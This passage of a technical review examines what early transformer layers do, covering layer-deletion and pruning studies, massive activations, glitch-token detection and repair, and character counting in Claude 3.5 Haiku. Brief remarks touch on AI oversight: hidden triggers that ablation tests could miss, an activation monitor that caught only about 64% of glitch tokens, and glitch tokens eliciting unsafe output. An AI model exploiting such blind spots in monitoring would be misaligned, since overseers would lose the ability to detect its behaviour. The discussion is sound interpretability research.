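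The probe for word meaning classified whether a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences, and it performed best near the middle of the model. For the last stage, the researchers ran a block of five layers twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, the model's predictions became more certain.

The evidence for the first stage mixes two ideas. One is that early attention heads gather the fragments of a word. For example, head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one. The other is that the first layer just extends the embedding table, so its output depends only on the current token. The athlete study showed that this holds for Pythia's first MLP, but it does not hold for GPT-2's first layer as a whole, because the attention heads there respond to neighbouring tokens.

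If the first layer mostly extends the embedding, the collapse after its deletion is weak evidence about word assembly. Lad and colleagues also list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion as a signature of detokenization, so that sensitivity isn't independent evidence that the fragile layers detokenize. They acknowledge that several stages may share a layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

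### Scoring layers by how much they turn the vector

Deleting every layer in turn and retesting the model is slow, so engineers often use a cheaper score. Block influence, from a 2024 pruning paper called *ShortGPT*, measures how far a layer turns the vector that passes through it:

BI = 1 − cos(h_in, h_out),

averaged over many tokens. A score of 0 means that the layer left the vector's direction unchanged.

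Block influence scores a layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output. Since residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, this makes early layers look more important than late ones that add just as much. For example, if a late layer receives (10, 0) and adds (0, 1), the cosine between (10, 0) and (10, 1) is 0.995, so the layer scores 0.005. If an early layer receives (1, 0) and adds the same vector, the cosine is 0.707 and the score is 0.293, almost sixty times as high.

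*ShortGPT* concluded that language models have more redundant layers than people expect. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues pruned models using a similar score. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026), Gromov and colleagues found that reasoning tasks require more layers than factual ones.

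In later work, whether early layers scored highest depended on the model. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, scored only the attention layers of five models. The early ones tended to score higher in Mistral and Llama, but in the two Qwen3 models only the first stood out. The researchers then removed up to 16 attention layers, starting with the lowest-scoring. Llama 2 7B's performance barely fell at first, with accuracy on an easy science test dropping from 0.763 to 0.742 after eight removals.

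That result doesn't show that a model can do without its early attention layers, because their high scores mostly kept them from being removed. Removing MLPs does more damage than removing attention layers at any depth. Tropeano and colleagues cite earlier work in which Mistral's average accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.534 without eight of its MLPs, but only to 0.697 without eight attention layers.

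Hinostroza and colleagues argue that the score itself is unreliable. They prove that, for any labelled dataset with no duplicate inputs, a transformer can exist that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong once its lowest-scoring layer is removed, even if that layer's score is arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a layer after the late layer reads only the second coordinate and multiplies it by 100. The late layer's small addition then determines the answer, despite its score of 0.005. Another layer could score highly by making large changes to a coordinate that nothing reads.

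The proof shows only that such a transformer can exist, so the paper also reports experiments on real ones. Layers were deleted from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time, and accuracy was measured on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's score and the damage from deleting it had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo looked unimportant by its score, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%.

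Their alternative is to measure the damage directly:

relevance = 1 − (A_without − r)/(A_full − r),

where A is accuracy with or without the layer and r is the accuracy of random guessing. (If accuracy without the layer falls below r, they count the top of the fraction as zero.) On a test with four options, a fall from 75% to 50% gives 1 − 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a coding dataset.

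These comparisons leave out the first two and last two layers, which Hinostroza and colleagues describe as obviously relevant outliers. Their criticism therefore casts doubt on rankings of the other early layers based on block influence alone, but not on the collapse after layer 0 is removed.

### Early layers that a model can lose

Most pruning studies have used multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to rank a few given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and gave the models the harder tasks of solving word problems, writing code and summarising articles. Deleting some of Qwen's early layers had minimal effect, but deleting layer 2 sharply reduced performance and made the output repetitive. The researchers generally excluded layer 0 from the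 deletion tests because the results without it were so poor.

The kind of failure also varied with depth. Early and late layers were particularly important for preventing text from degenerating into repetition. Arithmetic failed when the researchers deleted middle layers in Llama or deeper layers in Qwen, often while the text still read well. To check that the problem wasn't just long answers, they asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and looked only at the first token of each answer. Llama's accuracy still fell substantially without layers near the middle. This fits the idea that early layers do general work and more specialised skills depend on later ones, although the pattern comes from only three models and differed between them.

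*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to give the early layers a larger role. At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to score the answer options of a multiple-choice question, then subtracted the highest score of any wrong option from the score of the right one. This margin was negative through much of each model and turned positive at a particular depth. The paper calls the layers before that point the Silent Phase and reports that pruning them causes performance to collapse immediately.

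To test this, they repeatedly deleted the layer with the lowest block influence and recalculated the scores. The table compares a lightly pruned version of each model, which still worked, with a more heavily pruned version that had collapsed.

| Model | Layers | Margin turns positive | Deleted without collapse | Deleted at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 18 | 21–24 | 17–28 |
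| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 19 | 21, 23–25 | 14, 19–29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | Layer 30 | 2, 30–32 | 1, 2, 24–32 |

Both Llama models collapsed with all of their early layers in place. The Silent Phase takes up more than half of each model, so its fragility isn't specifically a fact about early layers. Qwen3 4B also survived the deletion of layer 2, deep inside its Silent Phase, which is hard to reconcile with immediate collapse. (The collapse labels and the lists of deleted layers come from two related science tests, so the match may not be exact.)

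A better-supported finding is that the layers just before the turning point matter more than their neighbours. Without layer 17, Llama 3 8B averaged 68.7% across seven tests, compared with 74.8% without layer 16 and 75.9% without layer 19. Shi, Liu and colleagues limit their claims to multiple-choice questions. The type of task could matter for Qwen, since one model still worked without layer 2 on a multiple-choice test and another did badly without it on generative tasks.

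### Whether early errors compound

Pruning can also remove part of a layer by setting some of its weights to zero. The share of weights that are zero is the layer's sparsity, and engineers have to decide how to distribute sparsity across the model. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that early layers should keep more of their weights because errors that begin there compound.

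They define the error at layer i as

Eᵢ = ‖WᵢXᵢ − W̃ᵢX̃ᵢ‖²,

where Wᵢ and Xᵢ are the layer's original weights and input, and the tildes mark the pruned versions. Part of the error at the next layer comes from its own missing weights, and part arrives from layer i. From this they derive

Eᵢ₊₁ > σ²Eᵢ,

where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the next layer's pruned weights, roughly the least that the matrix stretches a vector it doesn't erase. A larger error at one layer therefore raises the minimum error at the next.

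The inequality is a weak guarantee because it allows errors to die out. If σ is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum error falls to a quarter of its previous value at each layer, and after ten layers it is less than a millionth of the original error. The derivation also treats each layer as a single matrix and drops the term through which the two parts of the error could cancel. The lemma behind the inequality fails when a matrix erases some directions, because an error along one of them disappears completely.

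The practical results are better evidence. Huang and colleagues increased sparsity by the same amount from each layer to the next. For an average of 70%, this might mean 60% in the first layer and 80% in the last. On Llama 2 7B at 70% sparsity, their scheme lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.10 and raised average accuracy by 10.50%. So protecting the early layers of this model helps, whether or not the theory explains why.

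Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, measured what happens to an error on its way up. They added random noise to the output of one layer, with a size equal to 1% of the vector's length, and left everything else intact. At each later layer, they divided the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors by the length of the undisturbed one. They call this the relative drift, R, and summarise layer ℓ by the ratio

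r_ℓ = R_last/R_ℓ,

averaged over inputs. A ratio above 1 means that the later layers amplified the disturbance, and a ratio below 1 means that they absorbed it.

In Llama 2 7B, later layers amplified noise added in the early layers and damped noise added in the middle or late layers. But when the researchers reduced the noise to 0.01%, it grew with depth wherever they added it. They suggest that small disturbances pass through the network almost linearly, while larger ones trigger nonlinear steps, such as normalization, that push the vector back towards its usual path.

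Some of this absorption may be dilution. Suppose a disturbance of length 1 enters a vector of length 100, and later layers add the same 200 units along that vector in both runs. The relative drift falls from 1% to about 0.33%, and the angle between the two vectors shrinks too, although nothing has corrected the error. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it would reduce tiny disturbances too, and those grew. Dilution also makes the amplification of early noise more striking, since early disturbances grew faster than the vectors they were added to.

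Jing and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the compounding theory. In a fully pruned model, the total error can grow with depth even while later layers partly absorb many individual errors. There is still a case for protecting early layers, but depth alone doesn't determine the ratio, and layers a few places apart can differ substantially.

### Why removal can be catastrophic

The model's failure to assemble words from fragments probably causes some of the damage, but it doesn't match what happens when layer 0 is removed. The key heads for joining two fragments in Llama 2 7B are in layer 1, and failed assembly tends to produce a specific misreading rather than the thinly spread predictions seen without layer 0. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the damage at single-token words with the damage at the last fragments of split words. *The Remarkable Robustness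 of LLMs* averages its results over both.

Unfamiliar input better explains the collapse when layer 0 is removed. Throughout training, layer 1 receives vectors that layer 0 has changed. After the deletion, it receives raw embeddings, which may differ in length and direction from anything its weights have adapted to. It then passes unusual output to layer 2, and the disruption continues through the later layers. Swapping the first two layers is similarly catastrophic even though every weight is still present, so missing components can't fully explain the collapse. But a swap may also prevent a computation in layer 1 that needs layer 0's output, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of unfamiliar input.

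Replacing the first layer's output with its average could help separate them, since it would remove what the layer adds about the particular token while keeping the input to layer 1 closer to its normal range. Lad and colleagues considered this method but chose complete removal to stay consistent with their swaps. Another test would be to briefly retrain only the layers above the gap. If performance recovered quickly, much of the original damage probably came from the mismatch.

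A third explanation involves massive activations, a few enormous values that appear in the vector at one token, usually the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a single layer. In Qwen3 4B this is layer 7 of 36, at about the boundary between the early and middle layers. A normalization step before that layer's MLP rescales each token's vector and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. The first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions with large weights, so it comes out larger than the others. The MLP then amplifies it much further and adds the result to the residual stream.

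The first token's vector is now hundreds of times larger. The next layers add little by comparison, so the vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle of the model. It is also nearly the same for every input. Shi, Wang and colleagues tried questions, mathematics and open-ended text, from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long, and the jump in size always occurred at the same layer.

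This matters for attention because a head's weights must add up to 1. A head that has nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere, and it often chooses the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The next layer normalizes the vector again before attention, so the enormous length disappears and only the direction matters. If h₀ is the normalized vector and W_K is the matrix that prepares vectors for comparison, the first token's key is

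k₀ = h₀W_K.

Since h₀ hardly changes from one text to another, neither does k₀. Heads can therefore use the first token as a fixed reference point.

To test how much the model depends on the first token, Shi, Wang and colleagues took a version of Qwen3 4B that they had fine-tuned on instructions and set that token's input to attention to zero from layer 7 onwards. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 64.43% to 37.89%. When they fine-tuned the model with this input missing, accuracy reached 62.24%. The later layers evidently rely on the first token because they learned to do so in training, and they can learn to perform almost as well without it.

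It is less certain that one layer explains attention sinks. Shi, Wang and colleagues found a sink already present in layer 7's attention, which runs before that layer's MLP, and attribute it to a fixed direction that had formed earlier. When they removed that MLP, large activations still appeared for a while before fading. They tracked only activations in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose.

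Massive activations are also an unlikely explanation for the collapse at layer 0, because they don't form there in any of the ten models listed. They form at layers ranging from 2 in Mistral 7B to 7 in the Qwen3 models. Deleting layer 0 might still prevent them from forming later, but nobody in these studies checked. In Qwen2.5 7B they form at layer 4, but Shrestha and colleagues single out layer 2 as the early layer with a sharp drop. Different numbering conventions might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

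### What the damage can establish

A model can depend heavily on something very simple. The massive-activation vector is almost constant, so a researcher could replace it with a stored copy, yet accuracy falls by more than a third when attention can no longer read it. The size of a drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the missing computation was.

A collapse also doesn't show that researchers understand the layer poorly. Even a complete explanation of Pythia's first MLP wouldn't make the model any more robust to losing it. A collapse is even weaker evidence that the layer matters for safety. Removing the first layer would presumably stop a model from deceiving anyone, but it would also stop the model from answering factual questions. To connect a layer to deception specifically, researchers would need an ablation that changes deceptive behaviour and leaves most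 other behaviour alone.

It is equally easy to overinterpret a removal that does no harm. Two layers may do overlapping work, so that either can compensate for the loss of the other. Llama 3 8B averaged 73.7% without layer 18 and 75.9% without layer 19, but 66.6% without both. A test can also miss the behaviour that a layer affects. Tropeano and colleagues pruned attention layers and measured how well standard explanation methods identified the words behind a model's answer. The quality of these explanations sometimes changed considerably while accuracy stayed the same. A layer that responds to a rare hidden trigger could look dispensable on any test that doesn't contain the trigger.

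These experiments don't refute the advice to treat early layers as a black box, because someone who follows it still runs those layers as usual. The noise experiments are more relevant because they concern whether an early error shows up later. Noise added to early layers is amplified, which is mildly reassuring because an amplified disturbance should be easier to notice. But random noise isn't much like misreading "Mozambique" as "Martinique", which gives later layers nothing unusual to amplify.

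A more direct test of the preprocessing premise would replace the early layers' output instead of deleting it. Researchers could compute each token's vector after layer 5 from only the last ten tokens of text, insert it into a normal run, and run the remaining layers. They would have to keep the first token's special vector, since losing it could by itself make performance collapse. If performance held up on a wide range of tasks, the early layers would look like the generic, local preprocessing the premise describes. If one task failed while the others were unaffected, some of the computation for that task must begin in the early layers and depend on text outside the ten-token window.

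## Glitch tokens, and whether repairing them requires opening the early layers

Removing a layer affects almost every input, but some faults affect fewer inputs and can begin in the embedding table, before any layer runs. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library. Without the space, the tokenizer produces the single token "fortawesome", and the model describes a fort-building game instead.

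"Fortawesome" is a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that makes a model misread or misreport its input, often because the token was rare or absent in training. Opponents of the visibility premise worry about such errors. But researchers have repaired most of the glitch tokens they tested without explaining what any layer does, which favours the black-box premise.

### How a vocabulary entry ends up under-trained

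Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single bytes or characters. It counts the adjacent pairs in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each merge becomes a rule. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the rules in order of priority until none fits.

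Suppose one rule joins "rast" and "ructure" into "rastructure", and a later rule joins "Inf" and "rastructure" into "Infrastructure". The fragment "rastructure" stays in the vocabulary because the second rule uses it. But almost every "rastructure" in ordinary text becomes part of a longer token, so the model rarely receives the fragment by itself.

Tokens can also be rare in a model's training data because its tokenizer was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to single documents in the tokenizer's training data. One document, a list of solutions to a word game, put the names of Swiss German dialects into the vocabulary. They also confirmed 67 severely under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data. They confirmed only 14 in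 Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same collection of text as the model.

When a model has separate input and output tables, training adjusts a token's input row only if the token appears. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay λ, the row of a token that never appears is, after n steps,

eₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ e₀.

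If ηλ is 0.00001, half a million steps shrink the row to less than 1% of its original length. Without weight decay, the row keeps its random starting values. In both cases, the vector that enters layer 0 contains no information about the string's spelling or meaning.

### Finding glitch tokens from the embedding table

Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to glitch tokens in 2023 with posts on the forum LessWrong about strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which produced strange output from GPT models. Many of the strings were usernames or parts of usernames. A later post, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, uses a recreation of GPT-2's training data to trace nearly all of that model's remaining unidentified glitch tokens to their sources. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 182,517 tokens from seven models and found that glitch tokens tend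 to cluster in embedding space.

Land and Bartolo turned this kind of regularity into an automatic detector. For models with separate input and output tables, they look for input rows with a small norm (length), as the decay formula predicts. Some models use one table for both purposes, and then every training step changes every row, because training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction. For these models, the detector averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused, calls the result u, and scores each row Eᵢ by its cosine distance from u:

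Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u)/(‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

A low score suggests that a token is a glitch token. The model is then prompted to repeat each of the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores, and a token is confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

A full search ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data, to check how many glitch tokens the top 2% of the embedding-based ranking missed. It confirmed 191 glitch tokens, 175 of which were in that top 2%. The embedding table was therefore enough to flag about 92% of them without examining any layers. Across the models tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

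Low embedding norms miss some glitch tokens in some newer models. GPT-5 shares a tokenizer of about 200,000 entries with gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025. About 936 rows in the gpt-oss embedding table have norms of around 2, compared with 233 for "The". The model probably never saw those tokens in training, but nearly all of them are reserved entries or single bytes that users are unlikely to type. Some of the highest norms in the table belong to stranger strings, including phrases from Chinese gambling sites and pieces of Abkhaz words. When asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam.

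That mistake doesn't seem to come from an empty vector, since the model seems to have captured roughly the right meaning but not the exact string. GPT-5 also recognised some of the odd Chinese phrases, which suggests they occurred at least occasionally in its training data. But common English words have high norms too, so norms alone can't identify these tokens.

*GlitchMiner* (2026) reports that detectors based on embedding patterns can miss glitch tokens that don't fit the pattern. It instead searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token. That search might also miss tokens that the model misreads confidently. Testing every vocabulary entry takes longer but doesn't require assuming what a glitch token looks like inside the model.

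Tang and colleagues also cite two reports of glitch tokens: a user's bug report about GPT-6 repeating tokens in an endless loop, and a forum post about Claude Opus 5. These are weaker evidence than systematic tests on open models. A loop, for example, can have other causes.

### Counting failures across a whole vocabulary

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published tests of every vocabulary entry in ten open models. They asked each model to repeat each entry exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They classified an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

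By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8 27B. Both rates fall by nearly half without the spelling and counting tasks:

| What counts as a failure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Any of the three | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

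A model receives a token as one vector, so it has to learn the spelling and length of the string separately. It can therefore understand a word but fail to count its characters, which is a different problem from never having learned the word. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures are mostly specific to particular tokens. But long strings are presumably harder to count, and a general weakness at counting could show up mainly on those. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, fails on only 12.38% of it, so the failure rate also depends on how capable the model is.

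Even repetition tests give very different counts of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. For the chat version of that model, *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,425 out of 32,000 entries, and *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports 4,743. Fan and colleagues first filtered out 229 unusable entries, and they ended their prompt with the opening words of an answer, which made it easier for the model to respond in the expected form. Land and Bartolo used a far stricter definition of failure and tested only the most suspicious entries. An exact-match test can also count small slips, such as a missing leading space, as failures.

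So 17% is not the share of tokens that Llama was never trained on, and it isn't directly comparable to Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%. Counts from a single test do suggest some improvement over time. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in version 0.3, a decline they attribute to larger and broader training data.

### Repair by choosing different tokens

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer produces smaller pieces. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8 27B, but the overall glitch rates rose to 18.91% and 12.74%.

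The rates rose because tokenizers build some normal tokens from glitch tokens. Without the rule for "rastructure", Qwen's tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure". It splits the word into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on a word it used to handle. In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Also deleting the rules for the pieces that form the glitch tokens broke even more normal tokens and didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens.

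Zheng and colleagues found that models tolerate unusual token splits on benchmarks, but these failures show that the tolerance has limits. When a model has to repeat, spell or measure an isolated string, it has little context to infer the answer from, so the choice of split matters more.

GlitchPatch therefore changes the tokenizer's output rather than the tokenizer itself. A lookup table replaces each listed glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. "Infrastructure" is still a single token because the table lists only glitch tokens.

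To build the table, the method treats each position between bytes as a point and links two points whenever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from the start of the string to its end is a possible substitute. The routes include splits that the merge rules would never produce, perhaps "ra" followed by "structure". A cheap score, based on how often the individual pieces and neighbouring pairs fail some short tests, narrows the routes down to eight. The model then tries each of the eight on 12 prompts, and the method computes

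U = N_fixed/12 − 2(N_broken/m₊) − 0.02(Δ/8).

N_fixed is the number of previously failed prompts that the model passes with the substitute, m₊ is the number it passed with the original token, N_broken is how many of those it now fails, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose a model originally passed 4 of the 12 prompts, and a three-token substitute fixes seven of the failures but breaks one of the successes. Its score is 7/12 − 2(1/4) − 0.02(2/8), or about 0.08, compared with 0.58 if it had broken nothing. The method keeps the best substitute if it scores above 0.05, has passed three separate tests, and then passes four more prompts that were not used in the selection.

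On average, this repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens in the ten models, and the mean glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The disputed definition hardly affects the result, since the repair rate is still 82.24% when only repetition failures count. The design guarantees that no normal token gets worse, because the table never contains one.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a replacement affected how the models handled the surrounding text. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring words changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They also ran four general benchmarks on all ten models. In the 489 cases where a question contained a replaced token, five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong.

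The repair rate depends heavily on the search. Splitting every glitch token by a fixed rule, such as undoing its last merge, repaired only 32–45% of them in the three models tested. Splitting them into single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, repaired about half. Restricting the search to pieces from a token's own merge history lowered the rate for Qwen3.8 27B from 87.50% to 73.82%. About 5% of that model's glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, so respelling cannot repair them.

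### Repairs inside the model

Three earlier methods intervene inside the model. Tang and colleagues ran all of them on their ten models and scored them with the same three tasks.

| Method | What it changes | Average repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Which tokens enter the model | 85.10% |
| GlitchEdit | The faulty token's row in the embedding table | 58.39% |
| GlitchProber | Neuron activations in later MLPs | 24.63% |
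| GlitchCleaner | Extra trained weights in later MLPs | 70.73% |

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchEdit, which changes the embedding table without training. In the configuration used for the comparison, it mixes the glitch token's row with the rows of up to ten normal neighbours. They also found that glitch tokens can lead models to produce unsafe output and that repairing the tokens makes this much rarer.

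GlitchProber repairs glitch tokens in much later layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of glitch tokens and normal tokens at each layer of Llama 2. The two distributions differed little in the first layers and most in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of 32. To repair a token, GlitchProber adjusts neurons in the MLPs of layers 19 to 28. It boosts neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and reduces the activations of neurons that are never active for normal tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on five models, this repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average. Extending the adjustment to the layers closest to the output made the repair less effective.

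GlitchCleaner adds a small trainable correction to MLP weights in the same range of layers. A switch turns it on only when the input contains a known glitch token, so other inputs go through the original model. Fan and colleagues trained the correction on prompts to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the right answers, and reported an average repair rate of 86.88% on the same task. The correction may have memorized many of the answers. The lower rate in Tang and colleagues' comparison might partly reflect their broader set of tasks. Tang and colleagues also developed GlitchPatch, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

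### Where the fault sits

Zhang and colleagues interpret the growing differences as an error that is barely noticeable in the first layers and grows through the later ones, much as errors can compound in a pruned model. Fan and colleagues found the same growth in Mistral and took it as a reason to apply their repair in the later layers.

But the largest difference, like the peak of a probe curve, may not be near the cause. MLP activations may be larger in later layers, which would increase the distance between any two groups. That wouldn't explain why the differences in attention weights also grew, since those weights always lie between 0 and 1, but the choice of token could. If the measurements come from the last token of the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues' definition of an attention pattern suggests, the two groups can't differ there until attention has moved information from the earlier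 glitch token. Measuring at the glitch token itself would show whether the first layers already process it abnormally.

The repairs are better evidence because they are interventions. GlitchPatch changes only the input and leaves every layer's weights as they were. Most of the failures disappear, so the layers must be able to process the string in a different form. The main fault is therefore in the vocabulary entry and its embedding, before layer 0.

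Splitting a string into pieces reveals more about its letters, so it could help with spelling and counting even if the original embedding was good. But that explanation fits the repetition failures less well, and GlitchPatch repairs those almost as often. The model also gets better at predicting the text after a repaired token. On passages written to include glitch tokens, the loss on the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average. The replacement leaves those 32 tokens unchanged, so the improvement must come from better processing of what precedes them.

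GlitchProber makes its repairs late in the model and applies the same kind of adjustment to every glitch token, without learning the right answer for each. It still repaired 62.58% of the glitch tokens in Llama 2 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This implies something an input repair can't show: the identity of many of those strings is still available by layer 19, in a form that the later layers normally fail to use. "Nothing useful entered the model" is therefore too simple an explanation for these tokens, which may resemble the Abkhaz word that GPT-5 half understood.

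### Whether anyone needed to open the early layers

In practice, repairing glitch tokens mostly doesn't require analyzing the early layers. Land and Bartolo found the worst cases by examining the embedding table, and Tang and colleagues found a wider set by asking the models to handle each string. Neither team explained an attention head or an MLP in an early layer. The most successful repair in the comparison was the one that didn't change the model.

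GlitchPatch still depends on the early layers. Its substitutes work because those layers can assemble a string from pieces, but nobody can predict which pieces they will assemble correctly, so GlitchPatch has to test candidates one at a time. For Qwen3.8 27B, the search takes roughly 253,000 evaluations. Explaining the weights might make most of them unnecessary, and so might a predictor that detects failed word assembly a few layers in. But the whole search takes between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs, depending on the model. It is hard to justify months of reverse-engineering to save that time, even though developers must rebuild the table whenever the weights change.

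Glitch tokens are stronger evidence against the visibility premise. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise glitch tokens from later-layer activations, which is roughly what someone monitoring those layers would do. It found 64.47% of them across five models, and its precision was 100% only because the researchers retested every token it flagged. Without the retest, the best version had an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). These prompts asked the model only to repeat a string, and a monitor reading an agent's activations in the middle of a long task would have less evidence to work with.

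A researcher can cover much of this gap by checking the token sequence against a list of known glitch tokens before interpreting later layers. This small precaution doesn't require explaining the layers in between. Passing the three tasks doesn't guarantee understanding, though. When Tang and colleagues asked questions about things whose names contain glitch tokens, GlitchPatch raised the share of relevant answers from 43.7% to 69.3%. Some of the remaining errors come from tokens it couldn't repair, and others may involve things the model never learned.

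Such a list also can't cover the names and phrases that early layers assemble from several tokens, because there are too many to test. The model can combine the tokens into the wrong word even when each one passes all three tasks, and in those cases no row in the embedding table looks suspicious.

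## Early layers that count characters to place line breaks

Models often fail to state the length of a single token, yet many keep a rough count of the characters in a whole line. They need this count to predict text with fixed-width lines, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, where a new line starts whenever the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, keeps count. Its first two layers compute the count, which is a different task from joining fragments into words.

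### Whether "aluminum" fits

One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its first two lines contain 49 and 47 characters, and the third has reached "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". Claude receives a series of tokens with no indication of their lengths, so it needs something like this running total, in which each space belongs to the word after it (Anthropic's tokenizer may split the line slightly differently):

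| Token | Characters | Total since the line break |
|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 |
| with | 5 | 12 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 |
| number | 7 | 26 |
| 13 | 3 | 29 |
| , | 1 | 30 |
| also | 5 | 35 |
| called | 7 | 42 |

The line has room for only 8 more characters, and "aluminum" with its space needs 9. Claude predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. When the prompt describes element 50 instead, Claude writes "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters.

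The prompt doesn't state the limit, so Claude also has to infer it from the earlier lines. Those two lines only narrow it down to between 49 and 52, so even a careful reader couldn't be sure that "aluminum" is too long. More lines make the task easier. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude assigned high probability to breaks in the right places by the third line.

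### How attention heads add up the characters

The embedding table already contains information about each token's length. To show how attention could add these lengths up, Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that gives a small weight α to every token since the last line break and the rest of its attention to the line break itself. If the line break contributes nothing and every other token contributes a vector proportional to its length, the head's output after j tokens is

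α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)u,

where the ℓ's are the token lengths and u is a fixed direction. With α = 0.05, the eight tokens above give 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 units along u. This head would run out of attention after 20 tokens.

The real heads are cruder, and several of them produce the count together. One head in layer 0 attends to the line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line, while adding a vector that indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. The estimate is lower if the tokens are short and higher if they are long. Other heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points in the line.

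Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 is perfect), and 11 heads from layers 0 and 1 reach 0.97. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their explanation. They read how each head adjusts for token length from its weights. This comes close to the explanation that Nanda and colleagues wanted for their five MLPs, although a character count is a sum and the memorized facts those MLPs look up follow no rule.

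The counting also uses more than the nearest tokens. At about 4.5 characters per token, a count of 100 corresponds to about 22 tokens and a count of 140 to about 31. A model needs information from more than 20 tokens back to tell these counts apart, and after layer 1 a linear probe predicts counts up to 150 with an R² of 0.985. The truncated-context test had already cast doubt on the strong hypothesis that text from more than ten tokens back enters only after the early layers, and this result contradicts it. But thirty tokens is a short distance in a long document, so early layers might still make little use of text hundreds of tokens away.

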